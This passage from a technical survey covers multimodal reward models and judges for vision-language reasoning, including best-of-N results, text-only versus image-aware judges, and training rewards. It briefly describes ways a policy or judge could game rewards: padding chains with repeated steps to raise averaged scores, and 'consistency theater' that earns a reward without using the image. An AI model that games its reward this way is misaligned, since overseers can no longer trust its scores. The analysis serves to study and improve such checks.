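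Researchers can also keep the same labels and change how the judge learns from them. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a Bayesian method to train a judge on a later version of VisualPRM400K. The judge scored 62.23 on VisualProcessBench, 2.44 points above a standard process reward model trained on the same data.

### Choosing among several answers

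Wang and colleagues tested VisualPRM mainly by best-of-N selection. Using it to choose among eight solutions raised the average accuracy of InternVL2.5-78B, the largest model they tried, from 46.0% to 51.9% over seven benchmarks. The gain was 12.1 points on DynaMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only 0.7 on MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge in many subjects. *InternVL3* (2025), which describes the next generation of these models, uses VisualPRM in the same way for its reasoning and mathematics evaluations.

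The 5.9-point gain is over a single answer, so some of it would come from having eight answers to choose from. For the smaller InternVL2.5-8B, Wang and colleagues also compared the reward model with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer and needs no judge. They trained an outcome reward model on nearly the same solutions too, with one label per solution instead of one per step.

| Selection method | One solution (%) | Best of 8 (%) | Best of 128 (%) |
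|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.8 | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 32.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| VisualPRM | 32.8 | 41.2 | 44.0 |

With eight solutions to choose from, voting alone gained 6.0 points and VisualPRM gained 8.4. VisualPRM's advantage grew with more solutions, while the outcome reward model did no better with 128 than with eight. A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that a judge might overrate.

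Without the training, prompting a model to judge the steps worked barely better than choosing at random. The answers selected by InternVL2.5-8B were right 33.2% of the time, against 33.0% for a random choice, and the 78-billion-parameter version reached 34.2%. These models called most steps correct, so most solutions received similar scores.

The method of combining step scores also affects the result. Averaging gave 41.1%, taking the lowest step score gave 40.4%, and taking the highest gave 35.9%. The highest score does little to separate good solutions from bad ones because most solutions start with a step that scores close to 1. An average can be high despite a fatal error if the other steps are good. A solution with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.10 averages 0.78, so it ranks above a solution with five steps at 0.75. Taking the lowest score would rank the first solution below the second,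 but a good solution can then score badly because of a single misjudged step.

Ong and colleagues compared three ways of using a process reward model (PRM). The PRM can choose the best candidate for each step as the policy writes a solution, score each step of a finished solution and average the scores, or give a finished solution a single score. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks with their 7-billion-parameter PRM.

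| Policy | One answer (%) | Choosing each step (%) | Average of step scores (%) | Single score (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 53.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

A single score for the complete solution worked best, even though the judge was trained on labels for individual steps. Ong and colleagues suggest that seeing the complete solution helps, and they found that averaging step scores let through too many bad solutions. Using the judge to choose each step performed worst for all three policies with their 3-billion-parameter judge, and for one of the three with the larger judge. A policy that commits to the most promising next step cannot go back if that step is wrong.

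Averaging the step scores did worse than a majority vote for every policy in the table. Even the single score only matched voting for Gemma3-27B. On PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the PRM improved Gemma3-27B from 50.8% to 67.6%, but a majority vote reached 69.8% without a PRM. This casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that the PRM brought out reasoning ability that ordinary use of the model leaves hidden.

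When Ong and colleagues tested VisualPRM in their own setup, its gains were smaller than those Wang and colleagues had reported. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaging VisualPRM's step scores added 2.1 points on MMMU, 0.3 on MathVista and 1.5 on MathVision, compared with 3.6, 2.5 and 5.9 in the original paper. For the 32-billion-parameter version, averaging lowered accuracy on MMMU from 66.0% to 62.4%. Ong and colleagues used a different prompt, which told the policy to describe the image before reasoning about it, and VisualPRM may not have suited solutions in that form. With VisualPRM, a single score had no consistent advantage over averaging, so the best way to use a PRM seems to depend on how it was trained.

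### Judges that write before they score

VisualPRM gives scores without reasons. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model that first writes an assessment of the whole solution, then labels each step 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, with the assessment and its earlier labels as context. A step's score is the probability of 1, and a solution's score is again the average of its step scores. In one visual puzzle, the scores fell to nearly zero at the step that miscounted some shaded petals and stayed low for the conclusions that depended on the count.

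The researchers used Wang and colleagues' Monte Carlo scores but discarded the doubtful ones. They labeled a step incorrect if its score was at most 0.125 and correct if it was at least 0.75. With 16 continuations, that means at most two successes or at least twelve. This largely solves the guessing problem. A bad step followed by pure guessing among four options would get a "correct" label about once in 26,000 times, an "incorrect" label about 20% of the time, and no label otherwise. Hard questions remain a problem, because the heading in the letter example, with two successes, would still be labeled incorrect.

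To teach the judge to write assessments, Chen and colleagues had Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, analyze solutions with access to the reference answer. They kept an example only if Kimi's verdicts matched all the confident Monte Carlo labels. This filter kept 82.8% of the solutions whose steps were all labeled correct, but only 46.8% of those with at least one step labeled incorrect. The gap fits the low agreement Ong and colleagues found on incorrect samples. It could also mean that Kimi accepted steps too readily, since a model that marks every step correct will match the labels of any solution with no steps labeled incorrect. The final set had 1,378 solutions with about 5,500 labeled steps.

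The judge then trained on 40,000 more solutions by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on how well its verdicts matched the labels. The measure was macro-F1. For each class of step, correct and incorrect, F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right) with recall (the share of steps in that class that the judge finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

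Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 values, so a judge that labels every step correct gets a low score. Random guessing scores about 50 on VisualProcessBench.

VRPRM scored 69.18 on that benchmark and VisualPRM scored 62.18, although the two judges started from different base models. Without the written assessment, VRPRM's score fell to 65.47, but that version also used a different output format, returning all its verdicts in one list. Writing the assessment raised the time per solution from 0.55 to 2.1 seconds. Replacing reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training on the same 40,000 solutions lowered the score from 66.77 to 61.22.

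The gains in best-of-8 selection were much larger. Across six benchmarks, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 58.7% for the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, from 40.6% to 64.0% for the 26-billion, and from 48.9% to 72.0% for the 38-billion. VisualPRM added 3.8 to 6.4 points in the same test.

VRPRM's gain may come partly from its ability to solve the questions, as well as from better checking of steps. It started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model than the InternVL2.5 policies, and it writes out its own analysis before scoring anything. It could therefore work out the answer itself and then favor solutions that agree. That would still be a good way to choose answers. Comparing the selected answers with VRPRM's own would help separate the two abilities, but the published results don't include that comparison.

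VisualSPARK, a 2026 judge for mathematics questions with images, also writes a rationale before its verdict of correct or incorrect. It was trained on Monte Carlo labels. Ghasemlou, in *Auditable Step Verification for Vision-Language Reasoning*, reports a macro-F1 of 81.3% on held-out verdicts. If those verdicts were also checked against Monte Carlo labels, the figure measures how well the judge reproduces those labels, errors included. It is not comparable with VRPRM's 69.18, which measures agreement with people.

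### When the scores beat a simple vote

VisualSPARK's scores can also be used to weight a vote. Each answer receives the sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it, so two high-scoring solutions can outweigh three low-scoring ones. On 7,980 free-form problems, the weighted vote gained 5.26 points over a single answer. Ghasemlou reports that this was 98.6% of the gain from an ordinary majority vote, which must therefore have been about 5.33 points. Weighting thus made the vote very slightly worse. Both votes gained far less than the 25.57 points possible from choosing a correct solution whenever one of the eight was correct.

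Weighting votes by a judge's scores changes little when most of the scores are high. Suppose three solutions reach one answer and score 0.84 each, while two reach another and score 0.95 each. The totals are 2.52 and 1.90, so the majority still wins. To overturn a three-to-two vote, the minority's average score must be more than one and a half times the majority's.

*Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026) tested Ong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge on 4,651 school exam questions in 11 languages and found that it gave competing solutions similar scores. The judge intervened only when no more than four of eight solutions agreed. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated the solutions, accuracy rose from 65.60% to 66.05%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the stronger Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell from 81.49% to 81.40% because the judge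 corrected 51 wrong answers but replaced 55 correct ones with wrong ones. The gap between the judge's top two scores was no help in identifying the harmful changes, since it averaged 0.048 for those and 0.049 for the corrections.

Baxevanakis and Yang also used the judge to choose which partial solutions to continue at each step. This took 8.7 times as much computation as majority voting and was 0.39 points less accurate. The average score for a reasoning step was 0.849, too high to separate good steps from bad, and on 71.9% of questions all the remaining solutions gave the same answer. Part of the loss in accuracy may have come from the setup, because the policy first described the image and then had to reason from the description alone. They note that earlier work with a similar search had beaten best-of-N selection on mathematics questions with images.

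These results suggest that a PRM helps most when it is strong relative to the policy. Ong and colleagues' judge beat voting with 7- and 12-billion-parameter policies and tied with it at 27 billion. VRPRM, which had a newer base model than its policies, had by far the largest gains. The pattern has exceptions, and the tasks also differed: Wang and colleagues' successes came mainly on mathematics, whereas the exam questions covered subjects from physics to Islamic studies. For a strong policy on unfamiliar material, it takes less computation to let the policy finish its solutions and choose the most common answer than to use a PRM. In the exam experiment, doubling the maximum length of each solution added 3.7 points, far more than any judge did.

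### Steps that describe the image

Some steps describe the image, and a PRM learns to check them only if its training data include perception errors. Ong and colleagues divided each solution into a perception part, which describes the image, and a reasoning part. According to o4-mini, 86% of the incorrect steps were perception errors. The researchers then trained versions of their PRMs without the solutions that contained these errors.

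To test the difference, they took 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzle images and had GPT-4.1 write a second version of each with one small mistake, such as a wrong color or number. The judges with full training had F1 scores of 66.8 (3 billion parameters) and 70.3 (7 billion). Those trained without perception errors scored 33.3, which is what a judge gets on this balanced set by approving every description. Leaving out perception errors also made the judges worse at selecting answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy, average accuracy fell from 53.4% to 51.1% for the smaller judge and from 54.0% to 51.5% for the larger one. The loss was under one point with a 32-billion-parameter policy, perhaps because it makes fewer perception errors.

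Newer models may also crop an image or draw on it as part of their reasoning. *Discriminative Visual Process Rewards for Scaling Thinking at Test-Time with Images* extends step scores to these operations, which earlier multimodal PRMs could not evaluate.

Even with the right training, a low score for a description could mean that either the policy or the judge misread the image. *Grounding the Score* (2026) therefore adjusts the step scores based on how well the visual facts the policy relies on match a separate reading of the image.

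## Whether the reasoning matches the image or the recording

A perceiving judge has at least a chance of noticing that a policy has misread an image or misheard a recording. A text-only judge has much less to go on, yet several methods use one, including Audio-Thinker for reasoning about sound. (AudioRubrics, another audio method, has its judge listen to the recording.)

### What a judge can tell from text alone

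The case against text-only judges is a short argument:

1. A chain of reasoning about an image or a recording rests on perceptual claims.
2. A text-only judge has nothing to compare these claims with, so it gives the same chain the same score whether the claims are true or false.
3. Where the soundness of the chain depends on these claims, the score therefore measures only how plausible they sound.

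Most steps in reasoning about images seem to depend on the image. In an audit for *Grounding the Score*, annotators examined 1,780 steps from solutions to questions in five image benchmarks and marked 73% as needing the image. They counted doubtful cases as needing it, so the true share may be lower.

Even without the image or recording, a text-only judge can catch some errors, such as a chain that counts four cups in one step and five in another, or one that contradicts a number printed in the question. But misreading one ordinary value as another creates no such contradiction.

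A test in *Grounding the Score* suggests that plausibility is a weak guide to whether reasoning is correct, though plausible claims are presumably true more often than implausible ones. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored 67.46 (macro-F1) on VisualProcessBench when it received the image and a list of facts read from it. With neither, it scored 48.23, about the same as random guessing. This judge was trained with images, so one trained on text alone might do better without them.

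In the well chain, a delay of 2 to 2.5 seconds seems plausible. The answer options don't rule it out, because they cover depths from 0 to 400 m, which correspond to delays of up to 10.2 seconds. A text-only judge that corrects the echo formula but accepts the false delay will arrive at 0–100 m and reject the correct answer.

### Text that stands in for the missing input

A text-only judge can check perceptual claims if it also gets text that supplies the facts, such as the known answer, a caption or a reference solution. The table shows whether each would let a judge catch two false delays in the well question, assuming the judge does the physics correctly.

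| Text the judge receives besides the chain | Delay of 2–2.5 s | Delay of 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | missed | missed |
| Caption: a person speaks, then a splash | missed | missed |
| Correct answer: 200–300 m | caught | missed |
| Reference solution that gives the delay as 8 s | caught | caught |

The correct answer helps because the judge can work backwards from it. A depth of 200–300 m means a delay between 7.0 and 8.7 seconds, which rules out 2.5 seconds but not 7.5. The answer to a yes-or-no question would usually reveal much less. A reference solution gives the crucial facts, but a chain may mention details that the solution leaves out, such as the reverberation in the example about the well. The judge can't tell whether the policy got those details from the recording or made them up.

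Without the image, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 54.93 when given the list of facts and 52.49 when given a caption instead. The list therefore recovered about a third of the 19-point loss, and the caption just over a fifth.

### Checking the visual premises separately

The list of facts is part of Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), the method that *Grounding the Score* introduces. It is meant to prevent mistakes like one by VisualPRM, which approved a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that was not in the image.

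EVPV first prompts the policy to attach to each step the visual fact that the step depends on, or to write "null" if there is none. These facts form a checklist. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, the extractor, then reads the image and the question and lists the relevant facts in a fixed format. The facts are numbers (a cylinder is 8 cm high), relations (two lines are parallel) or structures (a cone sits on a cylinder), and the extractor gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. The extractor runs only once per question, and EVPV reuses its list for every step of every candidate solution.

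A program then compares the checklist with the list and gives each claim a support score p. A number matches if it is within 15% of the extracted value, and its score is then the extractor's confidence in that value. A claim with no matching fact gets 0, and a claim that the program can't interpret gets 0.5. The reliability of a solution with M claims is essentially the geometric mean of their scores:

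r = exp((1/M) × Σ ln(p_j + 0.000001))

Finally, EVPV multiplies the judge's reward for each step that depends on the image by a factor between 0 and 1:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (r − 0.5)))

Rewards range from −1 for a step that is certainly wrong to +1 for one that is certainly right. Steps marked "null" keep their existing reward.

If all four claims in a checklist have a support score of 0.95, α is 0.99. If one of them scores 0 instead, reliability falls to 0.03 and α to 0.009, so the rewards for all the visual steps drop almost to zero, including steps that describe the image correctly.

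The matching is rough. A count of seven objects matches an extracted count of eight, because the difference is just under 15%. For relations, the published formula compares the words in the objects' names but ignores their order, so "AB is greater than CD" would match "CD is greater than AB".

The researchers attached EVPV to six outside judges, which they prompted to call each step correct or incorrect. The judges always received the image, and with EVPV they also received the extracted facts as text. The table gives macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench.

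| Judge | Alone | With EVPV | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.57 | 54.29 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.22 | 59.26 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.13 | 68.64 | 1.51 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 62.77 | 64.91 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.19 | 59.99 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.51 | 65.45 | 6.94 |

All six judges improved overall, although scores fell in 4 of the 30 combinations of judge and source benchmark. By the published formula, the reliability score cannot have produced these gains. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never turns approval into rejection or the reverse, and macro-F1 depends only on that verdict. The gains must therefore come from the facts the judges read. (The paper also reports small changes in macro-F1 when the threshold of 0.5 in the formula for α varies, which the formula can't explain, so the code may differ from it.)

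Qwen3-VL-235B, the model that wrote the extractor's training examples, gained the most. It could presumably have read many of these facts from the image itself, so it may not have been fully using the image when it judged. But it was given correct solutions when it wrote the examples, and those would have indicated which facts mattered.

An inaccurate or incomplete list of facts can be worse than no list. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 62.11 with the image and no list, 59.82 with a list whose facts had been scrambled, and 35.77 with a severely incomplete one. When annotators checked the extractor on 534 questions, 82% of its facts were correct, and it found 92% of the facts needed for a solution. Relations were the least accurate, at 74%. The policies also left gaps in the checklists. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, wrote "null" for 10.6% of the steps that needed the image,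 and the largest, with 38 billion, did so for 1.2%.

The reliability score can matter in best-of-N selection, where the size of each reward counts. EVPV rescales the rewards to between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean as the solution's score. When reliability is low, it pushes a visual step's reward towards neutral, whether or not the judge was right about that step. Suppose a solution has one visual step, which misreads the image, and three sound steps that each score 0.90. If the judge misses the error and gives the visual step 0.90 too, the adjustment lowers the solution's score from 0.90 to 0.78, as intended. If the judge catches the error and gives the step 0.10, the same adjustment discards this correct objection and raises the solution's score from 0.52 to 0.78.

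In best-of-8 selection, the trained EVPV judge still did better on average than VisualPRM. Over six benchmarks, InternVL2.5-8B averaged 36.7% with a single answer, 45.1% with VisualPRM and 46.4% with EVPV. For the 38-billion-parameter model, the averages were 48.5%, 54.1% and 58.3%. According to the paper, the gains are largest on benchmarks that demand a lot of perception. An exception is the vision-only part of MathVerse, which puts the problem in the image. With the 8-billion-parameter model, EVPV scored 29.5% on it and VisualPRM scored 35.8%. EVPV also trailed with the 26-billion-parameter model and was about a point ahead with the largest. None of the published ablations turns off the reliability score, so its share of the gains is unknown.

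### Rewarding chains that fit a caption

A training reward can also rely on a stand-in for the image, such as a caption. In *PaLMR*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a detailed caption of each training image without seeing the question. They treat these captions as verified visual facts, although a model wrote them. They also selected one reference response per question from several attempts by the untrained policy.

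During training, a text-only judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the question, the caption, the reference response and a new response. It decides which response is better, with particular attention to conflicts with the caption. The reward is

R = v × (0.9 × a + 0.1 × f)

where v is 1 if the judge prefers the new response and 0 otherwise, a is 1 for a correct answer, and f is 1 for correct formatting. A well-formatted response that wins the comparison earns 1 if its answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. A response that loses earns nothing, even if its answer is right.

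This goes further than adding a process score to an outcome reward, which still gave the lucky guess in the well question a positive advantage. If the caption gave the delay as eight seconds and the judge preferred the reference, the chain containing that guess would receive no reward.

One training example pairs an image of colored shapes with the question of how many gray matte objects there will be after one more is added. The caption lists one gray cylinder. The reference response starts from zero, while the trained model counts the cylinder and correctly answers two. A judge can tell from the caption which response fits the image.

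But winning the comparison doesn't prove that a chain is grounded. The result also depends on how good the reference is, so a chain with false claims can win and an entirely accurate one can lose. The judge's instructions also list helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, so the judge may prefer a response for reasons unrelated to the image.

On 100 responses to geometry questions, the judge agreed with people about visual errors more than 88% of the time. It agreed less often when it scored responses one at a time, so Li and colleagues had it compare responses instead. Agreement fell to about 60% when the judge gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning made training steps take 37.5% longer than with standard GRPO.

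The next table compares the accuracy of models trained with standard GRPO and with PaLMR on the same questions. HallusionBench tests whether models are misled by visual illusions or by habits of language, and the MathVerse figures are for its vision-only part.

| Policy | HallusionBench, GRPO → PaLMR (%) | MMMU (%) | MathVerse (%) | MathVista (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 70.9 | 57.8 → 59.3 | 45.9 → 47.5 | 74.1 → 73.8 |
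| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.1 → 71.5 | 64.0 → 66.8 | 49.7 → 51.3 | 72.9 → 74.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.3 → 75.2 | 64.6 → 65.3 | 60.8 → 60.0 | 77.5 → 78.3 |

Most results improved for the two Qwen2.5 models, but the newer Qwen3-VL-8B gained little. Li and colleagues suggest that its reference responses were too weak because they came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If a policy beats its reference nearly every time, v is almost always 1 and the reward depends only on the answer and the format. These benchmarks score only answers, so the gains are only indirect evidence that the reasoning became more faithful to the images.

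PaLMR's rule of withholding all reward from the loser had no clear advantage in accuracy over adding a bonus of 0.5 when a response was right and also won the comparison. With the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.2% on MathVerse, compared with 47.5% under PaLMR's rule. On two general benchmarks, it scored the same 59.3% on MMMU but 65.0% on MMStar, where PaLMR reached 67.1%. The researchers found training more stable with PaLMR's rule.

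### Making the judge describe the image first

A judge that receives the image doesn't need captions, but it may make little use of the image. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) cite evidence that a model attends less to an image the more it writes. A judge that writes a long comparison first would therefore rely on the image least when it gives its scores.

MJ1, a judge for pairs of responses, starts by describing the images. It then lists the claims in each response and checks them against its descriptions. Finally, it compares the responses on the relevant criteria and scores them from 1 to 10, with no ties.

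An untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, judged slightly better when a prompt told it to work in this order. Guessing would match the preference labels 50% of the time. The model's agreement with them rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 pairs of edited images, and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 pairs of answers to visual reasoning questions. The second gain is only about eight pairs and could easily be chance.

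Kumar and colleagues then trained the judge on about 70,000 comparisons. The reward for each verdict was up to 0.2 for correct formatting, plus 1 for agreeing with the preference label and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, they swapped the two responses, along with the descriptions, claims and checks the judge had written about them, and had the judge redo only the comparison and the scores. It received the consistency reward if it still preferred the same response.

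Trained this way, MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test of multimodal judges, compared with 58.5% for its base model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the visual reasoning part, MJ1 scored 76.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 79.5%. The researchers did not train a version that skips the descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from describing the images and how much from the training.

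In a test of whether the untrained model's verdicts depended on the images, consistency was highest with the correct images, lower with a blank image, and lowest with images from other questions. Accuracy fell close to chance with both blank and wrong images. Wrong images may have lowered consistency more than a blank one because a judge that describes the wrong scene will find conflicts with claims written about the correct one.

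The consistency reward can't detect a false description, however, because the description moves with the response when the order is swapped. If a judge wrote "the splash comes after two seconds" for the well question, it would find the well chain's delay accurate in either order. Kumar and colleagues think it would be difficult, but possible in principle, for a judge to earn the reward through "consistency theater", coherent output that has nothing to do with the image. The reward for agreeing with the preference labels discourages this only on pairs where the judge can't identify the better response from the text alone.

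### Judges that barely use the image

Giving a judge the image resolves the objection to text-only judges only if the judge uses the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this, using pairs of answers to questions about images. People had marked the better answer in each pair, and each judge had to choose the same one, first with the image and then without it.

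| Judge | With image (%) | Without image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 | 64.94 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28 | 62.46 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 59.96 |

These figures are for MLLM-as-a-Judge, one of two benchmarks in the study. On the other, VL-RewardBench, the image added between 1.9 and 4.0 points.

Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness bias, their term for preferring the more detailed answer whether or not the image supports it. To measure it, they had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. They then compared a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a gap of 59 points. Picking at random would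 have given 50% on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 40.6 points.

The overall score hides much of the problem because the less informative answer was the better one in only 32% of the pairs. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, overall accuracy fell to around 55%.

In one example, the question is what a park is called. The correct answer was that the image doesn't show the name, but the judge preferred an answer with an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. When the same model was asked the question directly, it answered that the name couldn't be determined from the image, so it had the relevant ability but failed to apply it when judging.

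Informative answers tend to be longer, but length explains only part of the bias. Among pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points and Gemini's 33.7. Mislabeled pairs could also contribute, because a judge that rightly preferred the more informative answer would be marked wrong. The researchers did correct the labeling errors they found. The newest judges in the study date from 2025, and later ones may use images better. The study also compares only complete answers, so it doesn't show how much the bias affects the scoring of individual steps.

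If the bias extends to reasoning about sound, it would favor the well chain, which looks more informative than a short chain that puts the splash at eight seconds and gives the right depth.

Zou and colleagues tested whether extra text helps GPT-4o use the image when it judges answers. Adding a caption left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.8%, because captions often omit the details in dispute. Having GPT-4o answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference raised its accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the less informative answer was better. But this also made it reject correct details that its own answer had left out, and its overall accuracy fell to 65.1%.

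In their own method, BIRCH, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrected versions into one text that covers every detail either answer mentions, and compares the originals with that text. Overall accuracy rose to 75.8%, and accuracy on the pairs with a misleadingly informative answer rose to 45.3%, still below chance. In a timing test with a smaller model, BIRCH took about twice as long as ordinary judging.

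### Judging with and without a caption

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a text-only judge with an image-aware one on a simpler task. The researchers asked models questions about images but showed them a blank image or the wrong one. The judges had to identify what the researchers call mirages, responses in which a model answers as if it had the right image.

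The text-only judge, GPT-4o mini, read only the response. The main image-aware judge, GPT-5.5, read the question, the response, a note on whether the image was blank or wrong, and a short caption of the image the model had actually received. It was image-aware only through the note and caption, since it didn't receive the image itself.

Two annotators labeled 420 responses without knowing the judges' verdicts, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives each judge's agreement with these labels as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It also includes GPT-4o mini as an image-aware judge.

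| Judge | All | Blank image | Wrong image, same subject area | Wrong image, other subject area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text-only | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5, image-aware | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini, image-aware | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o mini without captions and GPT-5.5 with captions each found about 96% of the mirages but also raised many false alarms. People counted 25% of the responses as mirages, while GPT-5.5 counted 39% and the text-only judge 49%.

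The text-only judge did nearly as well as the others on blank images, where a response either states that nothing is visible or describes something that isn't there. When a model is given the wrong image, its response may describe that image accurately, but a judge with no information about what the image showed can't recognize this.

Other errors by the text-only judge came from its instructions, which were taken from earlier work in which models received no image. The judge often gave no credit to responses that said the image was unrelated. For untrained models shown a wrong image from the same subject area, it labeled 134 of 190 such responses as mirages. The admission was in the text, so better instructions might have closed part of the gap.

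The advantage of captions also depends on whether garbled responses count as mirages. The main figures exclude them. When they are included, GPT-5.5 with captions reaches 0.84, but captions no longer help GPT-4o mini, which scores 0.65 without them and 0.63 with them.

Ahmed and colleagues used the judges to evaluate models before and after training them to decline questions that an image can't answer. In one set of responses, people found mirages in 39% of the untrained model's responses, while GPT-5.5 found them in 45% and the text-only judge in 74%. After training, the three figures were 12%, 14% and 15%. The trained model declined in fixed wording, which a judge can recognize without knowing anything about the image.

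The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.5 needed the images or could rely on captions. Its verdict was the same with the images as with the captions for 97.9% of 12,000 responses. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, for wrong images from the same subject area, where two images are hardest to tell apart from short captions.

The captions' success depends on the task. The instructions asked for at most twelve words naming the type of image and its main subject, without findings. That is usually enough to tell whether a response is about the right image, but not whether its interpretation of the image is correct. A caption of the well recording written to the same instructions would mention the voice and the splash but not the eight seconds between them.

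## One overall score for the quality of reasoning

Each check described so far tests for one kind of fault. A judge can also read the whole chain and give its reasoning a single quality score, whether or not the final answer is right. This holistic score can reward qualities that consistency checks and step labels miss. A chain may support its answer and contain no wrong step, yet still repeat itself, include irrelevant calculations or leave out half the evidence. Step labels apply only to the steps a model wrote, so they can't penalize a missing step.

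Scoring a solution by the average of its step scores can reward padding. Steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70. A model that restates one of the 0.9 steps three more times raises the average to 0.80 without improving the reasoning. A judge that reads the whole chain can lower the score for repetition.

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with the reasoning. A score of 0.3 might mean a wrong formula or a lot of rambling, and the policy gets the same reward for both.

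### A judge that learned from the policy's mistakes

In *SophiaVL-R1*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (May 2025) trained a multimodal model with a single score for the overall quality of its reasoning, which they call a thinking reward. They argue that rewarding each step ties a model to a rigid format and encourages it to repeat valid steps or add meaningless ones.

To build the judge, they first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and collected 470,331 of the responses it wrote along the way. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model from the same family, then read each response with its question and image and gave it a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its instructions told it to judge the reasoning, not the final answer, on five points:

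- whether each step follows from the one before
- whether the methods and facts are correct
- whether there are logical flaws, unsupported assumptions or incorrect steps
- whether the chain keeps to one language
- whether it is concise

The researchers chose these points after looking at the faults that appeared during GRPO training. None of the five directly covers whether the chain describes the image correctly, although a judge could count a misread diagram as an incorrect step.

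After filtering, 156,703 scored responses remained, with between 5,000 and 15,000 in each tenth of the scale. The judge is a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which was trained on these responses to predict their scores. It therefore learned to match the 72-billion-parameter model's ratings of reasoning, which may differ from the ratings people would give.

One published example asks for y in a parallelogram where a side of length 3y − 8 lies opposite a side of length 10. One response treated 3y − 8 as an angle, set it equal to 59 and got y = 22.33. Since that wasn't an option, it chose 6, which is correct. The judge gave this response 0.2, and gave 0.9 to one that set 3y − 8 equal to 10 and solved for 6. The judge was more lenient in another example, where it gave 0.7 to a response that the researchers classify as wrong and 0.9 to a correct derivation.

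The researchers also tested the judge on *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,250 pairs of responses to questions about images. The judge picked the better response in 48.6% of pairs, compared with 43.1% for the same model before training. Guessing would give 50%, but the benchmark is deliberately hard, and about three quarters of its pairs are ones that four small models all misjudged. The other 318 pairs concern reasoning and were not filtered this way. On these, the judge scored 54.4%, compared with 51.5% before training and 58.2% for GPT-4o mini. The gain of 2.9 points is about one standard error, so this test gives little evidence that the training taught the judge to recognize better reasoning. But the responses came from much stronger models than the policy, and the judge may do better on the kind of mistakes it was trained on.

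### Discounting scores that favor wrong answers

Because the judge makes mistakes, SophiaVL-R1 uses a variant of GRPO called Trust-GRPO, which gives the thinking reward less weight when it seems unreliable. The policy writes eight responses to each question. Let μ_c be the average thinking reward of the responses with right answers, and μ_w the average for those with wrong answers. The trust weight γ is

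γ = 1 if μ_c ≥ μ_w

γ = exp(μ_c − μ_w) if μ_c < μ_w

and the total reward for response i is

R_i = o_i + 0.3 × γ × exp(−step/T) × t_i

where o_i is the outcome reward, t_i is the thinking reward and T is the total number of training steps, 1,500.

In one published case, the judge gave a score of 0.7 to a response with an arithmetic error, more than it gave to a correct one, and γ was 0.74. In another, a response that identified six key points scored 0.8, while one that correctly identified eight scored 0.

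The weight γ reduces the effect of such mistakes but can't remove it. Thinking rewards lie between 0 and 1, so γ never falls below about 0.37.

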